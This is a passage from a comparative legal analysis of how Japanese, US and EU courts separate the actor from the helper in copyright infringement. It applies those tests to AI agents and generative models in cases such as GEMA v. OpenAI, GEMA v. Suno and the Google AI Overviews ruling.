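Some critics complain that the karaoke doctrine has no clear basis in the statute. Tamura points out that *Club Cat's Eye* was a decision about particular bars, and that lower courts turned its two considerations into a general rule. In *Rokuraku II*, Justice Kanetsuki replied that the doctrine is ordinary legal interpretation. That reply is convincing where the operator does part of the copying itself, as with the recorders. It is less convincing for the customers in *Club Cat's Eye* who sang alone, because nobody from the bar took part in the singing.

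The open-ended test that has largely replaced the doctrine may be harder to predict. Under the karaoke doctrine, a judge at least examined each fact to see whether it showed control or profit. Tamura objects that a general weighing of circumstances does not tell anyone which facts matter or how much. He compares two cases about live music:

- In 2008 the Osaka High Court considered concerts that outside musicians organised at a restaurant. The musicians chose the songs, sold the tickets and kept the money, and the restaurant charged no hire fee. The court held that the restaurant was not the performer.
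- In 2016 the IP High Court considered a bar where the musicians also chose the songs and kept the admission money, again without paying a hire fee. Citing *Rokuraku II*, the court held that the bar's owners were performers, because they supplied the stage and equipment and used the concerts to sell food and drink.

Tamura sees little difference between the two. Most disputes of this kind never reach a court, so businesses need a rule they can apply themselves. Defenders value the flexibility, and one expert at the SOFTIC seminar thought judges would find the Supreme Court's brief test in *Music School* convenient. A flexible test helps a judge who already has all the facts, but it offers little to a company deciding whether to launch a service.

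A more substantial objection is that people lose private-use exceptions. A person may scan a book at home for their own use, but a company that scans it for them infringes. The scanning company argued that authors lost nothing, because its customers had already paid for their books and it normally destroyed the paper copies. The authors answered that an electronic edition might have a different price and that files can spread. The IP High Court relied on the purpose of the exception. Only the person who will use the copy may make it, and excluding outside businesses keeps the amount of private copying small.

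The court's explanation fits the wording of the exception, and it is a fair reason to refuse the exception to a company whose staff do the copying. But it does not show that a company should count as the copier when a user operates the company's machine. The court must first decide who the copier is in that case, and its decision largely determines whether the exception applies.

Another concern is that the operator of a new online service may have to stop a service that it reasonably believed to be lawful. Once a court decides that the operator is the actor, the copyright owner does not have to prove intent or negligence to obtain an injunction. In *Winny*, the Supreme Court protected developers from guilt over a general possibility of misuse, but operators have no similar protection against an injunction.

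A possible reply is that the operator can buy a licence. This is realistic for music, where JASRAC manages millions of works and charges set fees, but it would not have helped the scanning company with authors who refused permission. Tamura himself doubts the result in *Music School* on grounds of fairness, because schools attract students by teaching hit songs and should pay something to the people who wrote them. He would have treated the dispute as being about the size of the fee. An expert at the SOFTIC seminar objected that the Copyright Act does not link profit to infringement in this way. If it did, rehearsal studios and cafés that lend out manga would be infringers too.

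Tamura's proposal would narrow the doctrine considerably. A court would treat a business as the actor only if it directly controlled the people who performed or copied, and profit would not matter. A business that merely supplied equipment or a service could face an injunction, but only if its users were acting unlawfully and the equipment or service was either specially made for that unlawful use or easy to alter to prevent it. Tamura would leave anything further to the legislature. The proposal would preserve the users' exceptions and give copyright owners an injunction against the worst services, but it depends on courts accepting that Article 112 covers helpers.

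### Beyond copyright

The karaoke cases interpret particular verbs in the Copyright Act, such as "perform" and "reproduce", so they do not set a general rule in Japanese law about who counts as the actor. In *Winny*, prosecutors charged the two users as the principal offenders for uploading the games and films, and charged Kaneko only as an accessory.

Trademark law comes closer. In *Chupa Chups* (2012), a case about goods listed on an online shopping mall, the IP High Court accepted that a mall's operator can be liable if it knows of an infringement and fails to remove it within a reasonable time. The operator had removed the listings promptly, so the court dismissed the claim. Tamura groups the case with the Osaka rulings on Article 112 because the court started from someone else's unlawful act and then considered whether an injunction could reach the business that provided the service.

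The idea of using another person as one's hands and feet applies beyond copying, since the IP High Court stated it in general terms in the scanning case. Tamura also notes that courts routinely hold a company directly liable when its staff copy a work, without identifying the employee who did it. But both the idea and these rulings concern control over people, and an AI agent is not a person. If an agent broke into a computer or caused an injury, a claimant in Japan could cite the karaoke cases only by analogy, and would still have to show that the operator had done what the relevant statute or general tort law prohibits.

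## How do American and European courts separate the person who acts from the person who helps?

### Netcom: a computer that copies whatever arrives

Under US copyright law, direct infringers are liable whatever they knew or intended. This rule became awkward once computers began to copy material that nobody at the company running them had seen. A federal court in California dealt with the problem in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group through a small bulletin board, which reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. The bulletin board's computer and Netcom's computers automatically copied his posts and stored them for some days.

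The court held that Netcom had not directly infringed. It said that there must still be "some element of volition or causation", which is missing if someone else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. This became the volitional conduct requirement, under which a direct infringer's own choice must be the close cause of the particular copy. Netcom had chosen to build and run its system, but nobody there had chosen to copy Erlich's posts. The requirement concerns causation, not bad intent, so someone who photocopies a book in the honest belief that its copyright has expired still meets it because they chose to make the copy.

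The claim that Netcom and the bulletin board's operator had helped Erlich was stronger. According to *Religious Tech. Ctr. v. Netcom On Line Communications Servs*, a summary by the digital rights group EFF, the contributory claim against the operator could go ahead because the copyright holders alleged that they had told him about the posts. The court thus considered knowledge under secondary rather than direct liability.

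### Cablevision: the customer makes the copy

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that customers would control from their living rooms, although the hard disks would be in the company's own facility. The federal appeals court in New York described the system in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Cablevision*:

1. Cablevision split its stream of television programmes in two. One stream went to viewers as before, and the other went to the recording system.
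2. The recording system held the incoming programmes in temporary memory for up to 1.2 seconds, whether or not anyone wanted to record them.
3. If customers had asked to record a programme, the system saved a separate copy for each of them on disk space reserved for that customer.
4. Customers later played their own copies through the cable boxes at home.

Film and television companies sued Cablevision for direct infringement only. The trial judge, Denny Chin, ruled for them on grounds that a Japanese court might have used. Cablevision owned and maintained the equipment, decided which channels customers could record and had a continuing relationship with those customers. He therefore considered Cablevision to have done the copying, even though customers asked for it.

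The Second Circuit reversed his decision. It found two choices that might count as volitional conduct: Cablevision's choice to design and run a copying system, and the customer's choice to order a copy of a specific programme. The court thought the customer was like someone using a video recorder at home, where the person who presses the button makes the recording, not the machine's manufacturer or owner.

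The judges accepted that choosing the channels brought Cablevision closer to the copying than a shop that lets people use its photocopier. But the company did not decide which programmes those channels showed, or when. It would have had much more control over a video-on-demand service, where it selects each programme itself.

The court also explained that a copy shop makes the copies when a professor leaves readings with the shop and an employee photocopies them, but the professor makes them when using a machine on the premises. The employee chooses to operate the copier, whereas a machine "automatically obeys commands".

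An AI agent doesn't exactly match either side of this comparison. No employee of the company chooses to make the copy, but the software does more than carry out a fixed command. Suppose a user asks for a briefing on an industry, and the agent selects and downloads 30 articles. The user did not choose those articles, so there is much less reason to treat the user as the copier than there was with Cablevision's customer.

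### Why Rokuraku II came out the other way

Cablevision would almost certainly have been the copier under the rule the Japanese Supreme Court set three years later in *Rokuraku II*, because the company owned the whole system and directed the programmes into it.

The recording needed both the company's feed and the customer's request, so causation alone doesn't show who made it. The Second Circuit gave priority to the choice of a particular programme, while the Japanese court gave priority to the work that allowed that choice to produce a recording. The American judges treated the feed as separate from the making of the customer's recording. They considered whether the feed's temporary memory held infringing copies and decided that 1.2 seconds was too short.

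The courts also had different alternatives to direct liability. The Second Circuit accepted a narrow idea of direct liability partly because contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection to copyrighted works," and it thought most of Judge Chin's points about control belonged under contributory liability. In Japan, injunctions are usually unavailable against helpers. This may help to explain why the Japanese court ruled differently, although it based its reasoning on the operator's own part in the copying.

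The American and Japanese courts also differed over transmission. The Second Circuit did not decide whether Cablevision or its customers transmitted a programme when customers played their recordings. It held that even if Cablevision did, the transmissions were not "to the public", because each used one customer's copy and could reach only that customer. In *Maneki TV*, the Japanese Supreme Court held that customers of a similar service were the public because anyone could sign up.

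*Cablevision* gives companies a fairly clear rule and lets people record television remotely much as they could at home. But it also rewards wasteful engineering. A company might store 10,000 identical copies of a programme, one per customer, because a single shared copy would weaken its legal position.

### Aereo: a company that looked too much like cable

Aereo designed its service with *Cablevision* in mind. For a monthly fee, subscribers could watch broadcast television over the internet, and Aereo paid the broadcasters nothing. It kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system tuned one antenna for that person alone, made a separate copy and streamed it with a delay of a few seconds.

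In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc* (2014), the US Supreme Court held by six to three that Aereo itself publicly performed the programmes. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion relied on the history of cable television. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable systems did not perform the broadcasts they carried, because the systems only helped viewers receive them. Congress rewrote the law in 1976 to reverse those decisions. The majority thought Congress had meant to cover Aereo's service too, because it was so similar to those systems.

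Unlike the early cable systems, which sent out signals all the time, Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked. The majority thought this made no real difference to viewers or broadcasters. It also thought the separate copies did not make the performances private, because Aereo was sending the same programmes to many people who had no connection with one another.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. According to the case archive Oyez, he argued that Aereo did not perform because it provided a platform and played no role in selecting what subscribers watched. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers library cards. He agreed with the majority that Aereo's business ought not to be allowed, but he wanted the broadcasters to rely on their other claims or on Congress. He also complained that the majority had not explained how similar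 to cable a service must be.

That complaint is fair, because a company can't easily test a new product for resemblance to a cable system of the 1960s. The majority tried to narrow its ruling by saying that a user's part in operating the equipment and choosing the content may matter for other kinds of service. Lower courts have mostly respected that limit. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), for example, the Ninth Circuit held that the volitional conduct requirement had survived *Aereo*. Because the Supreme Court ruled only on performance, *Cablevision* also remains an important authority on who makes a copy.

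### The American ways of reaching a helper

If the user is the actor, a copyright owner needs a theory of secondary liability to reach the company. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the standard tests to *Gershwin*, a 1971 appeals court decision. The main doctrines are:

- **Contributory liability.** Until March 2026, most courts required that the defendant knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.
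- **Vicarious liability.** This depends on supervision and direct profit, and knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Inducement.** The defendant distributes a product or service in order to promote infringement, and shows this aim through clear statements or other active steps. The Supreme Court now treats inducement as a form of contributory liability.

American vicarious liability resembles the Japanese karaoke doctrine because both depend mainly on control and profit. The owner of a bar where musicians infringe copyright may well have to pay in the United States or Japan. Unlike vicarious liability, the karaoke doctrine can apply even when the user has done nothing unlawful.

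This is why the lawful uses of the Betamax video recorder mattered in *Sony* (1984). Universal and Disney argued that Sony contributed to infringement by selling the recorder. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Some copyright owners, including the four major sports leagues and the children's presenter Mr Rogers, were happy for people to record their programmes. The majority treated home taping as fair use even if the owner objected. Ochoa recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, but Justice O'Connor changed her mind.

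The file-sharing service Napster, like File Rogue in Japan, kept a central index of songs while the files moved directly between users. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit thought the record companies would probably win on both contributory and vicarious liability, because Napster could search its index for infringing songs and exclude users. The Japanese courts also stopped File Rogue, but by treating the company itself as the infringer.

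Grokster and StreamCast then offered file-sharing software without an index of their own. They argued that *Sony* protected them because people could also use the software lawfully. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that *Sony* does not protect a company that actively tries to cause infringement. It relied on evidence that the companies had pursued Napster's former users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising when people used the software more. The Court added that the failure to filter would not by itself have made the companies liable.

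### What Cox now requires

Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, Cox received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' connections to infringement. It sent warnings and suspended accounts, but subscribers risked being cut off only after 13 notices. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it.

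Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), set out the only two ways in which a copyright owner can prove that a provider intended people to use its service to infringe:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encourages infringement through specific acts. Grokster and StreamCast did this when they promoted their software as a tool for infringement.
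- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" noninfringing uses.

A provider that knows about infringement does not become liable merely by doing too little to stop it. The music companies' claim against Cox failed because Cox had discouraged infringement and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. The companies argued that this rule would make a 1998 statute pointless, because the statute protects internet providers from secondary liability if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The majority replied that the statute creates defences and does not make anyone liable for failing to qualify for them.

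Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with limiting liability to two grounds. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help the wrongdoer succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intention if the defendant is substantially certain what will happen. Cox knew only which connection someone had used for piracy, and that person could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Sotomayor also pointed out that, under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection to a customer who announces that his last provider cut him off for piracy, without being liable.

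Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept that consequence and observe that the power company, the telephone company and a shop selling network cables would not be liable to the copyright owner either. Ochoa thinks the Court overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with a video recorder after selling it, but a service provider deals with its users continuously and can stop when it learns what they are doing.

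Which argument is stronger depends on the service. A provider that only carries data is much like a power company. The comparison is weaker for a business that receives each request and helps carry it out, as the operator of an AI agent may do. Even Cotropia and Gibson think the decision is clearest for companies that only carry data and leaves uncertainty for platforms that host content.

*Cox* also weakens one of the reasons behind *Cablevision*, in which the Second Circuit kept direct liability narrow partly because it expected contributory liability to protect copyright owners where necessary. A provider's control over a system and continuing relationship with its users can now establish contributory liability only if they help to prove inducement. Copyright owners therefore have more reason to argue that the provider itself made the copy.

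### What exposure a provider still has

A provider can still be directly liable if its own choice causes the copy, and *Cox* is no defence in that case. It can also be liable for inducing infringement or for providing a service tailored to infringement. Vicarious liability remains possible too, because the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the dispute.

The appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because the company did not profit directly from infringement. Subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The music companies pointed out that file sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic and that some frequent infringers paid for faster connections, but people also want fast connections for games and lawful streaming. Ochoa notes that most courts treat the power to end a user's access as sufficient control, so the financial benefit often decides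 the case. He expects copyright owners to claim vicarious liability more often, perhaps against services that earn money from advertising. A company that charged a fee for each infringing download would have a much weaker defense than Cox.

The first decisions after *Cox* show where lower courts see room for contributory claims. *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026), an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, discusses a case that authors brought against the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA supplied customers with a general toolkit for building AI models. The authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts for downloading and preparing a particular dataset that contained pirated books. In May 2026 the court considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit and let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use. At that early stage, the court assumes that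 the claimant's allegations are true. If other courts take this approach, a supplier could be liable for one feature of a product even if the product as a whole has lawful uses.

Courts have been inconsistent about whether a platform is liable for ignoring notices of specific infringements. A photographer said Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court let his claim continue and distinguished *Cox* because the company in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. But Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* describes a case in which the court rejected a claim that eBay had knowingly left up infringing listings it could have removed. The eBay decision fits the Supreme Court's opinion better, since the Court said plainly that knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough for liability.

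Advertising is riskier for a provider. A federal judge refused to set aside a $42 million judgment against a Ukrainian hosting company that had promoted services as "DMCA Ignored", a reference to the 1998 statute (Van der Sar, *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*).

Many other claimants have given up. The internet provider RCN says it is defending the last of the major record labels' lawsuits of this kind (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*). In July, *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that several claimants had also dropped their contributory infringement claims against AI companies.

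These decisions concern copyright, and other laws have their own rules on helpers. In US trademark law, for instance, a supplier can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge that rule as well.

### Europe: a deliberate and indispensable intervention

European Union directives contain no general rule on liability for helping someone else infringe copyright, so each member state largely sets its own. But the directives give copyright owners the right to control "communication to the public", which includes putting works online. The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted this right broadly enough to cover some businesses that an American court would call helpers.

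Under the Court's test, a person communicates a work by intervening deliberately, and in full knowledge of the consequences, to give others access to it. The intervention must play an essential role, and it is especially likely to count if those people could not otherwise, in principle, enjoy the work. The test developed from cases such as *SGAE* (2006), in which a hotel supplied television signals to its guests' rooms. In *Ziggo* (2017), the Court applied it to the operators of The Pirate Bay, although users supplied the files and exchanged them directly. The operators had indexed and organised the material so that users could find it, and they knew that much of it was infringing.

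**VCAST** offered a remote recorder for Italian television. Customers chose a programme or a time slot, VCAST picked up the broadcast with its own antennas, and the recording went to an online storage account the customer had with another company. VCAST argued that the recordings were lawful private copies.

In its 2017 judgment the Court of Justice accepted that people making private copies do not need to own the equipment and may use someone else's copying service. But VCAST also gave its customers access to the programmes. This was a new transmission, by different technical means from the original broadcast, and it needed the copyright owners' permission. The private-copying exception therefore did not cover the service. The result is closer to *Rokuraku II* than to *Cablevision*, but the Court did not have to decide whether VCAST or the customer made the copy, because it relied on what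 VCAST had done to supply the programme.

**YouTube and Cyando.** In 2021 the Court ruled on two German disputes together. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users had uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran a file-hosting service. The Court accepted that the platforms were indispensable to the sharing. This was not enough, because the operators also had to intervene deliberately. A platform operator communicates its users' unlawful uploads only if it contributes more than the platform itself, for example because:

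- it knows that a specific item is unlawful and does not promptly remove or block it
- it knows or ought to know that users generally share infringing material, and fails to take the technical measures expected of a reasonably careful operator
- it helps to select the infringing material, provides tools specifically meant for unlawful sharing, or knowingly promotes such sharing.

The Court said that a platform's profit motive does not prove that it acted deliberately, but that a business model encouraging users to infringe can be evidence that it did.

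In Europe, a platform that knowingly leaves an infringing file online can itself be the infringer, whereas under *Cox* the same knowledge and inaction do not establish even contributory liability in the United States. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Court's adviser in the European case, had objected to making knowledge part of the definition of the act. He thought that the users made the communication, and that national rules on secondary liability should determine whether the platform was liable for it. His approach separates acting from helping more clearly, but it would have left platforms with different rules in different countries.

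The judgment concerned the law before a 2019 directive came into effect. Under Article 17 of that directive, platforms that store and promote large amounts of users' uploads for profit communicate those uploads themselves, so legislation has largely settled who the actor is in their case. An earlier directive also entitles European copyright owners to seek injunctions against intermediaries whose services other people use to infringe, and they therefore have less need to argue for a broad definition of the actor to stop a service.

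Ocilion, an Austrian company, supplied internet television systems to businesses such as network operators, which offered them to their own customers. When several viewers chose to record the same programme, the system kept the first viewer's copy and gave the others access to it. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that the private-copying exception did not apply, because an indefinite number of people could use one person's copy. Cablevision had avoided this problem by storing a separate copy for each customer.

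The Court also held that Ocilion did not communicate the programmes to the public merely by supplying a network operator with hardware, software and technical help, because the operator gave viewers access. This was so even if Ocilion knew that people might use the system to watch programmes without permission. A developer that supplies a tool is thus less likely to be liable than the business that uses it to run a service, but the developer may still be liable if it does more than supply the tool.

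### The tests compared

| | Japan: who is the actor? | United States: direct liability | United States: secondary liability | European Union: communication to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Who manages the equipment and carries out the essential step? | Whose choice closely caused this copy? Owning and running the machine is not enough | For vicarious liability, could the defendant supervise the infringer? | Did the defendant play an essential role in giving people access? |
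| **Knowledge** | Not a fixed requirement, though expecting infringement can count against the operator | Not required | Not required for vicarious liability. For contributory liability, the defendant must intend infringement, and knowledge alone does not prove this | The defendant must act in full knowledge of the consequences. A platform may have to respond to specific or general knowledge |
| **Profit** | Often relevant but not always necessary | Not required | Vicarious liability requires a direct financial benefit | Relevant, but does not prove a deliberate intervention |
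| **User's choice** | Relevant but often not decisive | Often decisive if the user chooses the work and starts the copying. *Aereo* is an exception for a service resembling cable | The user must have infringed | The operator may be communicating the work even if the user chose it |

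## Whose act is it when a generative model produces unlawful output?

In the recorder cases, the person who pressed the button also chose what the machine would copy. A user of a generative AI model types an instruction, called a prompt, but the model determines the words, pictures or notes that come back. Someone who asks for a cheerful song about snow may get the melody of an existing song they have never heard.

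The company running the model may have chosen the training data, but nobody there decided to copy that melody for this user either. So perhaps nobody meets the American requirement of volitional conduct.

### Japan: guidance first, lawsuits later

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, did not want to wait for court decisions on AI to accumulate. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, a council of experts began discussing in July 2023 how the existing Copyright Act applies to AI. Ueno's *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* dates the resulting "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" to 15 March 2024. The General Understanding is an interpretation of the Act, so courts are free to disagree with it.

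The council's starting point was that the user who generates and uses infringing output is normally the infringer. But the developer or the company providing the service may be liable too. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, list two circumstances that make this more likely:

- The particular AI system produces infringing output very frequently.
- The company recognises that its system may produce output similar to existing works, but takes no measures to prevent this.

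According to APAA (2024), a business that knowingly collects infringing material to train its AI may, depending on the circumstances, be liable for infringements the AI later produces.

These factors resemble those the Tokyo High Court held against the operator in *File Rogue*. *Rokuraku II* might count more heavily against a chatbot operator, because the model runs on the operator's servers and the prompt would produce nothing without it. But a developer has usually finished training the model before the user types anything, while the recorder company in *Rokuraku II* was still supplying broadcasts when its users requested recordings.

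It is also unclear how often "very frequently" is. A popular chatbot could infringe in only one of every 100,000 answers and still produce many infringing copies a day. But the guidance remains relevant, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) still refers readers to it.

Newspapers have since brought the question to court. In August 2025, Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei jointly sued Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search service, and three companies in the Yomiuri group sued it separately (Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). Asahi and Nikkei each seek 2.2 billion yen, according to Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. They allege that Perplexity copied and stored their articles, ignored technical instructions meant to keep bots out, and attributed inaccurate summaries to them. The Yomiuri companies seek about 2.1 billion yen, according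 to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). In May 2026, both cases were pending in the Tokyo District Court, and Perplexity disputed the claims.

The recorder in *Rokuraku II* is a closer comparison for an AI search service than for a chatbot that answers from its training. If the newspapers can show that Perplexity fetches their articles in response to users' questions, Perplexity would be supplying the content at the time of the request, much as the recorder company did with its antenna.

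### GEMA v. OpenAI: who copies the lyrics?

A German court has considered a case in which a chatbot answered from its training. GEMA, a society that manages music copyrights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. Without searching the web, ChatGPT produced recognisable lyrics, some with invented lines mixed in.

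OpenAI argued that only the user makes the copy, because the prompt largely determines the content and starts the automatic process. It also complained that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the results. The lawyers had tried their prompts several times, and for some tests they had set up customised versions of the chatbot as "experts" in song lyrics.

The Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), relies on the concept of memorisation, which occurs when training changes a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model can reproduce some of the training data. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics at issue.

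German courts decide who makes a copy by asking who has control over the act, a test borrowed from criminal law. The court held that OpenAI had control because it had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and was responsible for their design, and because the models had determined the specific content of the answers. A user does not become the copier merely by triggering the process with a prompt. The court accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output, but it thought GEMA's prompts were too simple for that.

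German law treats the user as the copier in some automated services, such as an online radio recorder, where the company only supplies the equipment for a private copy. OpenAI compared its models to these services, but the court rejected the comparison because the models are not recording devices and OpenAI is responsible for what they contain.

GEMA also won on its claim that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public. The individual prompt matters less for this claim, because a company makes a work available as soon as people can retrieve it, whether or not anyone does. The court did not accept that OpenAI was like a hosting platform, which provides only the infrastructure for other people's acts.

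Much of this reasoning depends on the finding that the models memorised the lyrics. OpenAI maintained that its models reflect statistical patterns and store no particular text. If an appeal court agreed, OpenAI would still have trained the models that produced the lyrics, so it might still have controlled the content. But the comparison with a recorder, which contains nothing until the user chooses a programme, would be harder to dismiss. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed it as pending in July 2026.

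### Google's summaries and the reader who could have checked

In defamation, the equivalent question is who made the false statement. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* (2026) explains that some searches that included words such as "scam" produced summaries describing a publishing house and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices". Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that the AI had confused them with other companies and drawn connections not found in any of the linked sources.

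On 28 May 2026, another chamber of the same Munich court granted a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating the claims (PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026)). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because the AI had evaluated the search results and rewritten them in its own words and structure. It contrasted them with ordinary search results, which point to what other people have written.

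Google argued that users were responsible for checking the summaries themselves. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument. According to a reposted news item, techyes' *A German court says Google's responsible for false AI search results* (2026), one of the court's reasons was that only Google could check the statements, at least by comparing them with the websites it based them on.

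Taken literally, that reason is too broad, since a reader can open the links too. But a reader would have to open every one to discover that none contains the accusation, and the publishers suffer if most readers don't. Google's defence also differs from OpenAI's, because OpenAI said the user had performed the unlawful act, while Google said the user should have been more careful. Someone who merely reads a false summary has not told it to anybody, and the linked websites did not make the accusation either, so if the summary were not Google's statement, it would be hard to say whose it was.

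The ruling is provisional and comes from a court of first instance. Security Management (2026) reports that Google announced an appeal and described the decision as not yet final.

The Hungarian web portal operator Like Company sued Google for copyright infringement, alleging that its Gemini chatbot reused the company's articles in answers to users. The Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice, among other questions, whether the chatbot's provider makes the copy when the user's instruction matches an article's text or refers to it. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised that retrieving and reusing press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion does not bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of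 press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

The answer could affect *GEMA v. OpenAI*, because a European rule on chatbots could replace the German test the Munich court used, which looks at who controls the act. The Munich court observed that the EU Court had so far discussed who makes a copy only in cases about private copying.

### What two American rulings left open

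In two American cases decided in 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued companies that had used their books to train language models. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) summarised both decisions. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that users had received infringing text, and the judge said it would have been a different case if users had. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract training data produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Neither decision depended on who makes the copy when a user prompts a model.

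Both sides can draw arguments from *Cablevision*. A user who asks for the lyrics of a named song has ordered a copy of a specific work, like the customer who ordered a recording. But a developer that selects the training data resembles the video-on-demand provider that the Second Circuit contrasted with Cablevision, although a developer may select millions of works at once without looking at each one.

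### Does a detailed prompt make the user the actor?

The Munich court's remark about provoked outputs suggests a possible rule under which the actor is the operator if the prompt is simple and the user if it is detailed. The rule has some appeal because a user who specifies more leaves less for the model to determine. The same court had to apply the idea to much longer prompts in GEMA's case against Suno, whose AI generates songs.

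GEMA sued over the music of "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and four other pieces. To obtain the outputs, its employees and lawyers entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a general style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They entered the same prompt at least four times for each piece, and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit. The resulting recordings contained recognisable parts of the original music.

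On 31 July 2026 the court held that Suno had made the copies. The prompts contained entire lyrics, but the court described them as simple and open-ended because they specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno's models had supplied the music. Suno also could not rely on the EU rule that protects hosts of information provided by users, because the court regarded the songs as Suno's own information.

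The number of attempts made no difference either. The court reasoned that each run started from the same prompt and parameters, so repetition did not steer the model towards the original. It contrasted this with a user who keeps changing the input to push the output in a particular direction.

In deciding who the actor is, it is therefore useful to ask whether the prompt supplied the part of the work that the claimant says was copied. The prompt's length is a poor guide. GEMA's testers supplied the words, but the claim was about the music. If a lyricist had sued over the words in the same recordings, Suno would have had a much better argument that the user was responsible, because the user would have typed in exactly what the system copied.

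The court's point about repetition is less convincing if the user selects from the results. Someone who runs a prompt 176 times and keeps the closest match has chosen that version, even without steering any single run. GEMA said that several of its attempts had produced infringing songs and that it had picked the clearest examples. Selecting a song this way only weakly supports the claim that the user generated it, but it is a good reason to hold the user responsible for publishing it.

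A short prompt can also be very specific. "Give me the lyrics of" followed by a title identifies the work exactly but supplies none of its text. The Munich court treats the operator as the copier in that situation, while an American court that followed *Cablevision* closely might choose the user. The two approaches differ on whether choosing the work matters more than supplying its content, and counting the details in the prompt does not settle that question.

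The table applies both approaches to five prompts. The Munich results for the second and third prompts come from rulings, and all the other results are predictions.

| What the user does | Source of the protected content | Who controls the content? (Munich) | Who chose this copy? (*Cablevision*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a cheerful song and receives an existing melody | The model | Operator | Perhaps nobody |
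| Asks for the lyrics of a named song | The model | Operator | User |
| Enters the lyrics, title and style of a song and receives its melody | The model | Operator | Probably the user, if they wanted the original melody |
| Keeps revising a prompt until the output matches a known melody | The model, with the user steering it | Possibly the user | User |
| Pastes in an article and asks for a tidier version | The user | Probably the user | User |

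An operator still contributes to the output when a user steers the model, because even twenty careful prompts can extract a memorised song only if the song is in the model. It may be fairer to hold both liable. Under the Japanese guidance, the developer or service provider may be liable in addition to the user. The Munich court spoke of the operator losing control to the user, but it did not have to decide whether the operator would then escape liability.

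A rule based on prompts would also affect how claimants gather evidence. Copyright owners who test a system will keep their prompts simple, as GEMA's lawyers did with ChatGPT. The operator will want to show that real users usually obtain infringing output only with considerable effort, and may need its records of their prompts to do so.

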